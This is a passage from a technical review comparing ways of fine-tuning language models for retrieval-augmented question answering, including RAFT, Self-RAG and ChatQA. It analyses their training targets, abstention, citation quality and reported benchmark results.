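The target answer, A\*, consists of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote from the golden document, followed by the true answer. In one example, the question is which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The target quotes a sentence that connects the family to the Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi, then gives the answer.

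The target answer is the same whether or not the golden document is in the prompt, so when the document is missing, the model has to quote sentences that it hasn't been shown there. Zhang and colleagues want it to use memory here, and describe the method as "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". Memorised answers can be useful if the documents never change. But readers take a quotation as proof that the words are in the source, and the paper doesn't report how often the trained model invents quotations or gets them wrong.

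Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT on Llama-2-7B with five datasets. PubMedQA has yes-or-no medical questions, and HotpotQA has questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The other three ask for the correct code to load a model from the Hugging Face, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub collections. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and test prompt | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
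|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with documents | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Tuned without documents, none in prompt | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Tuned without documents, documents in prompt | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with documents | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

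A model fine-tuned to answer questions without documents can become less accurate when it receives them. Adding documents lowered such a model's accuracy from 61.1% to 42.6% on the Hugging Face questions and from 86.6% to 60.3% on TensorFlow Hub, though it helped the same kind of model on PubMedQA. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on questions and answers alone and adds retrieval later should check that the documents help.

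The gains from RAFT depend heavily on the reasoning in the targets. Without it, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 25.6% on HotpotQA and from 74.0% to 59.1% on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face score was slightly worse than that of the model that never saw a document. On Torch Hub, removing the reasoning helped a little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model overfits when its targets are very short. Reasoning that quotes the source also gives the model practice in finding the relevant sentence before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the quotations help or only the longer targets do.

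On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT with documents did no better than ordinary fine-tuning without them. The training and test questions share a fixed set of documents, so a model can memorize much of their content during training. These scores therefore don't show whether RAFT's answers came from the prompt or from memory.

A correct answer can come with unfaithful reasoning. In the paper's showcase example, the question is which screenwriter of "Evolution" also wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. According to the documents, David Weissman co-wrote that film, "The Family Man", and his credits also include "Evolution". The RAFT model correctly answers Weissman, but its reasoning puts Cage and Leoni in "Evolution" instead of "The Family Man".

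Zhang and colleagues varied P, the share of training examples that include the golden document, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the dataset, and they suggest that leaving the document out of some examples helps. But every test prompt in this experiment contained the golden document and four distractors, so it didn't measure what the models do when the document is missing. The evidence for including distractors in training is clearer. Models trained on the golden document alone generally did worse on retrieved documents than models trained with distractors. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA.

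*AccurateRAG* (2025), which describes a system for building question-answering applications, reports substantially higher scores than RAFT without reasoning on the same five datasets, also with Llama-2-7B. The system also fine-tunes its retriever, so better passages may explain some of the difference.

Recent work applies RAFT's basic design to new tasks. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) trains a model on the top four chunks from the same retrieval system it will use in the test. The target is a written rationale that stays the same regardless of which chunks are retrieved. *SimCRAFT* (2026) adds irrelevant passages when training agents to plan multi-step analyses of satellite and other remote-sensing data.

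### Search results in general instruction data

RA-DIT and RAFT mostly train on questions with known answers. *SAIL* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) instead adds search results to 52,000 general instructions, with up to three results from DuckDuckGo or Wikipedia for each. The target is a sentence that labels each result as "informative" or "distracting", followed by a response that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the results.

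A separate model labeled each search result by comparing it with GPT-4's response. It labeled a result "informative" if the result seemed to support the response more than contradict it, and "distracting" otherwise. If GPT-4's response was out of date, a newer, correct result would tend to contradict it and be labeled "distracting". SAIL therefore rewards agreement with what GPT-4 learned in training, which is a poor guide to whether a search result is correct.

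When GPT-4 judged the responses, search results raised SAIL-7B's score from 84% to 90% of GPT-4's own. Search results made the responses of several other small models worse. But on three multiple-choice tests, DuckDuckGo results raised SAIL-7B's average accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 for LLaMA-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from.

*InstructRetro* (2023) instead left retrieved text out of the instruction tuning of a 48-billion-parameter model that had used such text during pretraining. Its developers expected the retrieved text to be too noisy to help, and named instruction data with retrieval as future work.

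### Three targets for an unhelpful passage

Take the question of who runs Norvale again. The model still remembers Okafor, and the retriever returns only the article about the new ferries. A trainer could use any of these as the target:

- "Lind", the true answer, as in RA-DIT and the part of RAFT without golden documents.
- "The article doesn't say", as in unanswerable examples.
- "Okafor", the model's own closed-book answer, as in KAFT (knowledge-aware fine-tuning).

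Say the model initially gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.60, "The article doesn't say" 0.30 and "Lind" 0.01, with the rest spread over other replies. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each reply as a single choice with its own score, which the model converts into a probability. A small training step then changes the score of each reply in proportion to

(1 if the reply is the target, otherwise 0) − its current probability

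The table applies this to the three possible targets.

| Target | Loss | Change for "Lind" | Change for "Okafor" | Change for "The article doesn't say" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lind" | 4.61 | +0.99 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| "The article doesn't say" | 1.20 | −0.01 | −0.60 | +0.70 |
| "Okafor" | 0.51 | −0.01 | +0.40 | −0.30 |

"Lind" has the largest loss because nothing in the article or the model's memory points to it. The model can lower this loss by memorising the new fact, or by becoming more likely to name someone without evidence. It also learns not to say that the article lacks the answer. Training on an answer that is missing from the passage has a better effect when the fact is already in the model's memory. If the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the passage is about ferries, the target "Berlin" teaches the model to use its memory correctly. RA-DIT and RAFT don't check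 which questions the model can answer without a passage, so their examples may train both recall and guessing.

Training on the target answer "The article doesn't say" teaches the model to stay faithful to the passage. This works for Norvale, where the model's memory is out of date, but with the question about Germany it teaches the model to withhold an answer it knows. The user may want this if the passage is meant to be the only authority, but it makes a general assistant less useful.

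Training on "Okafor" changes the model least, because that was already its most likely reply. Across many examples, this kind of target encourages the model to use the passage if it has the answer and its memory if it doesn't. The model doesn't have to produce facts it never learned. But the user gets an outdated name, with no indication that the article doesn't support it.

RA-DIT can also train a model to ignore up-to-date passages, which RAG is meant to help it use. One of its datasets, WebQuestions, dates from 2013, while its copy of Wikipedia is from December 2021. If a fact changed in between, the retrieved chunk may give the new answer while the target gives the old one. Lin and colleagues don't say how many such examples there were.

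### What happens when researchers vary the passages or the targets

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, found little sign that training on true answers paired with unhelpful passages lowers accuracy, as would be expected if models learned to ignore passages altogether. They trained several versions of each model with the same true answers but different documents, then tested all of them with the top five retrieved documents. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four question-answering datasets.

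| Training documents | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Document with the answer, where available | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Random pick from the question's search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Document retrieved for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |

Training on documents from an unrelated search worked almost exactly as well as training on documents with the answer, so much of the improvement over the untuned models can't come from practice at reading relevant passages. The untuned Llama 2 scored 2.2% partly because its replies seldom matched the short reference answers word for word, and any of the training sets would teach it to answer in that format. The choice of documents also mattered less for newer models. The relative difference in average score between the best and worst training methods in the study, some of them more elaborate than these, was 16% for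 Llama 2 and 11% for Llama 3.

These results make it less likely that mismatched targets seriously harm ordinary question answering. They don't settle what happens when the passage contradicts the model's memory, which KAFT's experiments address more directly. The scoring also gives no credit for saying that the answer is missing, so the results don't show whether the models learned to guess.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did measure guessing, in *Sufficient Context*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of 2,000 examples, either keeping all the true answers or replacing 400 of them with "I don't know". In one version they chose the 400 at random, and in another they chose only examples whose passages a separate model judged insufficient to answer the question. The table shows the results, in percent, on two datasets of multi-step questions.

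| Training targets | Musique: correct | Musique: abstained | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| True answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient passages | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

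Training on true answers eliminated abstentions. On Musique, a few of the abstentions became correct answers, but wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers also rose, and correct answers fell. This is direct evidence that training on true answers can teach a model to guess.

Adding "I don't know" as a target answer barely helped, but the experiment was a weak test of the method. Only 44% of the HotpotQA training pool had sufficient passages, so a random sample of 2,000 would include roughly 1,120 examples without them. Replacing 400 of the targets with "I don't know" would leave about 720 that still trained the model to give an unsupported answer. Joren and colleagues also saved the version of each model with the most correct answers, which favours models that guess. They note that training was unstable and results varied widely between saved versions.

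*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether the model could answer each question without passages, and whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. The target was the true answer if either source could supply it, and "I don't know" otherwise. When neither could, training marked even the true answer, which RA-DIT uses as its target, as a bad response. The paper argues that rewarding it would encourage speculation. For Llama-2-7B, about a third of the questions in the Natural Questions test set could not be answered from either source.

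*Divide-Then-Align* starts from models that others had trained to cope with noisy passages. Two of them, RAAT and Ret-Robust, never abstained, even when the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they lacked the answer. The paper attributes this to their RAFT-style training, but the original Llama models didn't abstain in this test either. The results therefore show that the training failed to teach the models to abstain, whereas Joren and colleagues saw training remove an existing ability to do so.

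After the new training, which used preference pairs rather than target answers alone, RAAT abstained on 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer. Overall accuracy, which counts these abstentions as correct, rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. But accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.7% on questions that at least one source could answer. On questions that only the passages could answer, it fell from 61.7% to 52.8%, so the model had also become less likely to use good passages.

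Sun, Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, in which the target answer was "I don't know" whenever the passages lacked the answer, even if the model knew it. After this training, the model correctly answered 43.4% of the questions that it could answer only from memory, compared with 68.9% under the rule that took its memory into account.

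## How does Self-RAG teach a model when to retrieve and whether a passage supports its answer?

Self-RAG trains a model to judge passages and its own sentences as part of writing its answer. RA-DIT and RAFT use the true answer as the target whether or not the passage contains it, so neither trains its model to tell the two cases apart. Self-RAG also keeps the original answer as the target, but adds a label for whether the passage supports it. Asai and colleagues trained the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 with this method. The models cited their sources far better than other versions of Llama 2 and about as well as ChatGPT, though it isn't clear how much of the improvement over Llama 2 came from the labels.

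### Reflection tokens

The verdicts are reflection tokens, special tokens that the researchers add to the model's vocabulary. There are four kinds:

| Token | What it judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help with the next sentence | yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| IsRel | Whether the passage is useful for the request | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | Whether the passage supports the sentence | fully, partially, no support or contradictory |
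| IsUse | How helpful the whole response is | 1 to 5 |

The model writes its answer one sentence at a time. The first three kinds of token can occur with every sentence, and the usefulness rating comes once, at the end.

None of the four measures truth. The support token measures faithfulness, since its definition compares the sentence only with the passage, and the definition of usefulness explicitly excludes whether the response is factual. If the retriever returns Norvale's old company page, the sentence "Ruth Okafor runs Norvale" can get the best rating on every measure even if it is no longer true.

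Self-RAG's retrieval labels depend on the kind of request, not on what the model being trained knows. In the examples that define them, a question about the capital of France requires a search, even though the answer is widely known, while a request for a short story or the area of a circle does not. The labels can therefore teach the model which requests benefit from evidence, but not where its own knowledge is missing or out of date. *Divide-Then-Align*, by contrast, first tested what the model could answer without passages.

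### The critic

Labelling every training sentence by hand would be expensive, so Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label samples of 12,594 examples for retrieval, 19,317 for relevance, 11,181 for support and 3,831 for usefulness. They checked 20 of each kind themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness ratings.

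Self-RAG then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these labels to serve as the critic, a cheaper substitute for GPT-4. On examples not used in its training, the critic matched GPT-4's label 93.8% of the time for retrieval, 93.5% for support, 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness. In many of the usefulness errors, it confused ratings of 4 and 5.

Agreement with GPT-4 shows that the critic is accurate only if GPT-4's labels are accurate, and the instructions for judging support were inconsistent. They reserve "fully supported" for sentences almost identical to part of the passage. But the worked example gives that label to a sentence that says word embeddings help with text classification and synonyms, among other tasks, and the passage mentions neither of those two. The critic may therefore have learned a looser standard than the written definition.

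### Adding passages and verdicts to the training data

The training data for the final model, called the generator, consists of 145,619 requests and responses from existing datasets. About 92,000 are general instructions, and the rest are mostly factual questions, claims to check and conversations about Wikipedia topics. The critic and the retriever turn each pair into a Self-RAG example as follows:

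1. The critic predicts whether a search would help. If not, it adds only a usefulness rating.
2. If a search would help, the retriever looks for passages using both the request and the complete response as its query.
3. A program splits the response into sentences, and the critic decides which of them need a passage.
4. For each of those sentences, the critic judges the relevance and support of every retrieved passage. The program picks a relevant passage that supports the sentence at least partially, preferring the one that the retriever ranked highest. If there is none, it picks a passage at random.
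5. The program inserts the passage and the relevance verdict before the sentence, and the support verdict after it.

In one training example, the question is when season 7 of "The Walking Dead" came out. The target output contains a call for retrieval, a Wikipedia passage about the season, the verdict "relevant", the answer "October 23, 2016", the verdict "fully supported" and a usefulness rating of 5.

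The generator then learns to produce these targets by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The loss covers the reflection tokens and the response, but not the inserted passages. After training, the generator produces the reflection tokens without the critic.

The response stays fixed, and the program chooses a passage to fit it. This has two drawbacks. Because the search query includes the answer, the training passages are probably more helpful than the ones a user's question would retrieve. An outdated response can also make the program choose the wrong passage. Suppose a response still names Okafor as the head of Norvale, and the search returns both the old company page and the news report of Lind's appointment. The program will choose the old page because it supports the response. If the search returns only the news report, the model will learn to write "Okafor" after reading about Lind. RA-DIT's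 training data can contain the same mismatch, but Self-RAG at least adds a verdict that the passage doesn't support the answer.

### When the trained model searches

At inference, when the trained model answers a user, it can begin each sentence with a retrieval decision. The system doesn't have to follow the model's most likely decision. It searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

The default threshold δ is 0.2, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to "yes" and 0.75 to "no" will still search. Raising δ makes searches less frequent, and setting it to 0 makes the system search every time. Asai and colleagues used 0 for ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers with citations.

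The retriever then supplies several passages, usually five or ten. Conventional RAG puts them in the prompt together, but Self-RAG processes them in parallel and writes a separate candidate sentence from each one. It scores the candidates, keeps the best two, and extends each by another sentence in the same way. Because this beam search keeps two candidates, a slightly worse opening can still be used if it leads to a better continuation. Self-RAG finally returns the answer with the best overall score.

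### The score for a sentence

The score for a candidate sentence y written from passage d is

f = p(y | x, d, earlier sentences) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use

The first term is the model's probability for the sentence. The other three turn the verdicts into numbers, with default weights of 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The main text of the paper describes each s as the probability of the best verdict of its kind, but the appendix gives partial credit for intermediate verdicts:

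s_rel = p(relevant)

s_sup = p(fully) + 0.5 · p(partially)

s_use = −p(1) − 0.5 · p(2) + 0.5 · p(4) + p(5)

where the probabilities of each kind of verdict have first been rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if the model puts 0.6 on a usefulness rating of 5 and 0.4 on a rating of 4, then s_use is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8.

Suppose someone asks who runs Norvale, and the retriever returns the article about the new ferries and the news report of the handover. From the ferry article, which names no chief executive, the model writes "Ruth Okafor runs Norvale", which it remembers. From the news report, it writes "Daniel Lind runs Norvale". These are invented scores for the two candidates:

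| | Okafor, from the ferry article | Lind, from the news report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Relevance score | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Support: fully / partially / none | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Support score | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Total with default weights** | **1.90** | **2.45** |
| **Total with no weight on support** | **1.70** | **1.60** |

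With the default weights, the Lind sentence scores higher even though the model assigns it only half the probability of the Okafor sentence. If the weight on support is zero, the Okafor sentence scores higher. A developer can therefore change how strongly the system favours supported sentences without retraining the model. A stricter option is to discard every candidate that the model marks as unsupported.

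Under the formula as written, the verdicts matter even more for longer sentences, and the probability the model gives the sentence hardly affects its score. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, so 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give only about 0.01, while the three verdict scores can add up to 2.5.

### Results against a model trained on the same data

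The most informative comparison is with a Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the same requests and responses, but without passages or reflection tokens. Asai and colleagues gave it retrieved passages at test time. The table also includes ChatGPT with retrieved passages.

| Test | Same data, no passages or tokens | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, rarely viewed subjects | 48.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
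| TriviaQA | 57.3 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth (checking health claims) | 64.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 65.8 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy | 78.2 | 81.2 | 80.2 | – |
| ASQA, correct answers | 31.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 40.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 65.1 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 76.6 |

Self-RAG 7B scored higher on all the short-answer tests, by 1.5 to 9.1 points. On ASQA, its citations were much better but it gave slightly fewer correct answers, so citing sources well and answering correctly appear to be separate skills, at least on this test.

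### Where the citation gain comes from

Citation precision rose by 62 points. The systems differed in their training, in the choice among candidate sentences, and in how they produced citations, and any of these differences could have contributed to the rise.

The last of these makes the comparison uneven. The ordinary models had to follow a long instruction to put passage numbers in brackets after each claim. The control model had seen no passages during fine-tuning, so it had little practice at citing them. Self-RAG received no such instruction and didn't need one, because it writes each sentence from a single passage, which the system can cite automatically. A model that leaves out the numbers gets no credit for recall, even if the passages support everything it writes. The other models' scores suggest that following the instruction was a large part of the task. Llama 2 13B had a citation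 precision of 2.3, its chat-tuned version 19.8 and ChatGPT 65.1.

A cited passage must support its sentence, and passages attached to closed-book answers often don't, so automatic citation isn't enough. Writing each sentence from its passage probably helps a good deal, but a system could do that without reflection tokens.

When Asai and colleagues gave support more weight in selecting outputs at inference, citation precision increased without any change to the model. The answers became less fluent, perhaps because longer, smoother sentences tend to include claims that the passage doesn't cover.

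No experiment in the paper separates the three effects. A fairer control would have the ordinary fine-tuned model write one sentence from each passage, cite that passage automatically and choose the most probable candidate. Without that control, the 62 points are best treated as the effect of the whole system. The share due to training on reflection tokens could be much smaller.

### What happens when parts are removed

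Asai and colleagues trained smaller versions on 50,000 examples to study the parts of the method separately. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The ASQA column is the least reliable because it uses only 150 questions.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| *Changes to training* | | | |
| No passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Top passage always included, no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
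| *Changes at inference* | | | |
| Never search | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Search only if the model predicts "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Use only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Leave out the support score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

The model was not good at deciding when to search. The PopQA questions in this test are about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a month, so a search should nearly always help. But when the system followed the model's own prediction, accuracy was 28.3%, hardly better than the 24.7% without any searches. The model must have skipped the search on most of the questions where it would have helped. The full system did much better because its low threshold makes it search in many of those cases anyway. A model trained on all the data may decide better, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for it.

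PubHealth provides little evidence about the decision to search, because retrieval barely changed the scores. Training with passages did help there: the model trained with them scored 73.0% without searching, while the model trained without them scored 67.8%. RA-DIT's tuned model also kept an advantage when it received no passages. In both cases, some of the benefit of training on retrieved text must come from something other than reading passages at test time.

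Removing the reflection tokens lowered the score by 2.9 points on PopQA and 1.5 on PubHealth. The amount of training data mattered more on PopQA, where the model trained on the full dataset scored 54.9%, 9.4 points above the one trained on 50,000 examples. Removing the tokens had a much larger effect on ASQA, where accuracy fell to 18.1%. This is odd, because the model trained without either passages or tokens scored 31.0%. Always training on the top passage, even when it was irrelevant, may have made the model worse at long answers.

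### How reliable are the verdicts?

Human annotators checked a sample of 50 outputs from PopQA and the biography test. They agreed with the model's support labels 90.0% of the time on PopQA and 85.0% on biographies, and with its relevance labels 95.0% and 90.0% of the time. They also judged 92.5% of the PopQA answers and 70.0% of the biographies to be both plausible and supported. These last two figures exclude cases that the model itself had marked as irrelevant or unsupported.

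Some of the errors are easy to miss. When asked who wrote "The Lie", the model named Sam Harris, cited a passage about his essay "Lying", and marked the answer as relevant and fully supported. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it added that he was born in Moscow and was president of a producers' guild, neither of which is in the passage. The model wrote these sentences after deciding to continue with the same passage, and gave them no support verdict. The annotators still counted the verdicts in this biography as correct, because the one sentence with a support verdict was supported.

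In another biography, the model wrote that Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010, although according to the passage he stepped down in 2015. The model marked the sentence as contradictory. A system could use this label, which an ordinary model doesn't produce, to delete the sentence or warn the reader.

### Does the paper test knowledge conflicts?

For each model, Asai and colleagues take questions it answered correctly and check whether the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The answer was missing in only 2% of cases for Self-RAG 7B, compared with 15% to 20% for three instruction-tuned models. They don't test what happens when a passage contradicts the model's memory, and this analysis is the closest they come.

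Self-RAG's correct answers therefore rarely came from memory alone. But the model may have already known an answer that was also in the passage, and the analysis excludes wrong answers, which would include every case where the model repeated an outdated fact. A low figure could even mean that the model had become worse at recalling facts, rather than better at using passages.

The scoring formula gives some idea of how Self-RAG would handle a conflict. It should help if one passage contains the new fact and no passage supports the old one, as in the Norvale example. If the retriever also returns the old company page, the remembered answer is fully supported too. The formula doesn't favour newer passages, so if both answers score 0.90 for relevance, 0.85 for support and 0.80 for usefulness, the probability of each sentence decides between them. The model would probably give "Okafor" a higher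 probability, since its memory and the old page agree.

### Replications

The most careful replication is by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *RAGLAB*, a software library for comparing RAG methods. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on Self-RAG's published data, and a second copy of each on the same data with the special tokens removed. All four models used the same retriever and copy of Wikipedia. The table compares Self-RAG, set to search every time, with the copy trained without special tokens, which used ordinary RAG.

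| Test | 8B: ordinary RAG | 8B: Self-RAG | 70B: ordinary RAG | 70B: Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64.8 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.2 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| PubHealth | 66.2 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| Biographies | 83.7 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| ASQA, correct answers | 23.8 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 46.0 |

Self-RAG did worse than ordinary RAG on seven of the study's ten tests with the smaller model, but better on eight with the larger one. Zhang, Song and colleagues conclude that the larger model significantly outperformed the other methods, but each score comes from only 500 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The scoring may also favour Self-RAG. On PopQA, the larger model was more accurate than ordinary RAG but had a much lower F1 score (16.8 against 39.0), which measures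 word overlap with the reference answer and penalises extra words. Its answers were probably longer, giving them more chances to include the right name.

The 8-billion-parameter model also lost much of its ability to answer from memory. Without retrieval, it got 31.4% of TriviaQA questions right, compared with 68.0% for the copy trained without special tokens. The two 70-billion-parameter models scored about the same (76.6% and 76.4%). If the smaller model is typical, some of Self-RAG's reliance on passages may come from poorer recall.

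Letting the larger model decide when to search raised its accuracy on PopQA from 45.2% to 48.8% but lowered its ASQA score from 46.0% to 39.8% and its biography score from 84.0 to 77.1. The smaller model did worse on all three. The study reports no citation scores, so it doesn't test Self-RAG's biggest improvement.

Better retrieval and prompting may match Self-RAG's training on some tasks. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) asked systems to complete facts about little-known subjects, such as where the architect Bruno Zevi was educated. Their system, RC-RAG, searches with several phrasings of the relation ("educated at", "alma mater"), has GPT-4o-mini summarise the passages, and gives the summary to a model with no further training. On MALT, a dataset of rare facts, RC-RAG scored 58.6% with a chat version of Llama 2 7B and 61.0% with Mixtral-8x7B, while Self-RAG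 7B scored 54.2%.

RC-RAG's 4.4-point lead with a Llama 2 model of the same size isn't due only to prompting, because RC-RAG also had help from a stronger model and a better search. Self-RAG still did far better than RECOMP, which compresses passages before the model reads them and scored 37.1%. It had received no training on this task, which Alam and colleagues presented to it as ordinary questions.

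### Later methods

Like Self-RAG, RQ-RAG uses special tokens, but it uses them to improve the search itself. According to *Plan\*RAG* (2024), the method trains Llama 2 to rewrite a query, break it into parts or clear up an ambiguity. The system then follows several lines of search and chooses a final answer by the model's confidence or a similar measure. RQ-RAG thus addresses a weakness of Self-RAG, which can reject a poor passage but doesn't learn to write a better query.

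*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) reasonably groups Self-RAG with methods that improve answers by using more computation on each one. With two partial answers and five passages for each, the model may write ten candidates for a single sentence, while an ordinary RAG system writes one. Neither Asai and colleagues nor Zhang, Song and colleagues compare Self-RAG with an ordinary system that has the same computing budget, so some of its advantage may come from having more attempts.

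More recent systems often get a model to check its work by prompting alone, and some learn when to search by reinforcement learning. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey, describes agents that criticise their own drafts in ordinary language and revise them, sometimes with the help of a web search or a second model. Prompting also works with models whose weights are private. Zhang, Song and colleagues left Self-RAG out of their tests on GPT-3.5 because outside developers can't add special tokens to that model.

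## How does ChatQA teach a model to answer from documents and to say when the answer is missing?

When a training document lacks the answer to a question, ChatQA trains the model to say so, whereas RA-DIT and RAFT would train it to give the true answer. Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced the method in *ChatQA* for conversations in which a user asks a series of questions about a document. Their model that was best at abstaining did so on 69% to 78% of the questions its documents couldn't answer. The main results measure accuracy, which reveals little about whether the answers came from the documents.

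### Two stages of training

The first stage is ordinary instruction tuning on 128,000 examples, including casual conversations, requests for explanations, step-by-step reasoning problems and instructions written by other language models. It teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but few of the examples require it to read a document.

The second stage mixes three kinds of data:

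- 7,000 conversations about documents, with about five questions each. Human annotators wrote one version of this set and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote another.
- Existing datasets of single questions with a passage, such as SQuAD, NewsQA and TAT-QA, which covers financial tables.
- All the data from the first stage again, so that the model keeps its general skills.

Except in the unanswerable examples, the documents in the second stage contain the answer to the question, so the model is rarely trained to produce facts that its input doesn't support. Every prompt also includes an instruction to answer from the context and to indicate when the answer isn't there.

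### How to make a question unanswerable

For the human-written conversations, annotators played both the user and the assistant, and marked every part of the document relevant to each question. To make 1,500 unanswerable turns, Liu and colleagues then deleted the marked text and replaced the answer with "Sorry. I cannot find the answer based on the context."

Suppose the document is the news report of the handover at Norvale. ChatQA deletes the sentences about Lind and makes the apology the target answer to "Who runs Norvale?" RAFT makes much the same edit to some of its examples, but it would keep "Lind" as the target answer.

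The synthetic conversations have no marks to show where each answer came from, so the team used word overlap instead. They cut each document into chunks and gave each chunk a score:

4-gram recall = (four-word sequences of the answer that also occur in the chunk) / (all four-word sequences in the answer)

ChatQA removed chunks that scored above 0.5 and used the turn only if every remaining chunk scored below 0.1. For example, the answer "Daniel Lind took over as chief executive in March" has six four-word sequences. A chunk containing "Daniel Lind took over as chief executive on Monday" shares four of them, so it scores 0.67 and is removed. A chunk containing "Mr Lind has run Norvale since the spring" scores 0 and stays, even though it answers the question. The model would then be trained to say that the answer is missing when it is not.

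### ChatRAG Bench

To test the models, Liu and colleagues assembled ten existing datasets of conversational questions into ChatRAG Bench. Five have long documents that require a search, and the other five have documents short enough to fit in the prompt. Three of the ten include tables. The benchmark uses F1, the measure of word overlap with a reference answer, for nine datasets and exact match for the tenth, which involves arithmetic.

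ChatQA-1.0-70B, trained from Llama 2, nearly tied with GPT-4-0613, OpenAI's model from June 2023, averaging 54.14 across the ten datasets to GPT-4's 53.90. Both models are now several generations old. Without HybriDial, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia text and tables, GPT-4 led by 54.35 to 53.89. When human raters compared the two models' answers to 600 questions, they judged 69.1% of the pairs equally good, and preferred GPT-4's answer in 17.1% and ChatQA's in 13.8%. A later version trained from Llama 3, ChatQA-1.5-70B, had a clearer lead on the nine datasets other than HybriDial, averaging 57.14 to GPT-4's 54.35.

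A good score on this benchmark doesn't show that a model took its answers from the documents, since it may have learned them in earlier training. Questions that the document doesn't answer are more revealing, and the benchmark includes some. They make up about 20% of QuAC, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and 27% of DoQA, which comes from online forums about cooking, travel and films. A model gets credit on these questions for saying that it can't find the answer.

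### Which parts of the training matter

The team retrained the 70-billion-parameter model with parts of the recipe removed. Some of these runs used the synthetic conversations and others used the human-written ones, so for each run the table also gives the full recipe's score with the same kind of conversations.

| Change | Full recipe | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the first stage | 54.08 | 52.18 |
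| Leave out the second stage | 54.14 | 43.22 |
| Leave out the single-question datasets | 54.08 | 52.25 |
| Leave out the 7,000 conversations | 54.14 | 48.97 |
| Use synthetic conversations instead of human-written ones | 54.14 | 54.08 |

The second stage matters far more than the first, which other instruction tuning can replace. Applying only the second stage to Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B raised its score from 52.52 to 57.88, close to the 58.25 of the full ChatQA-1.5.

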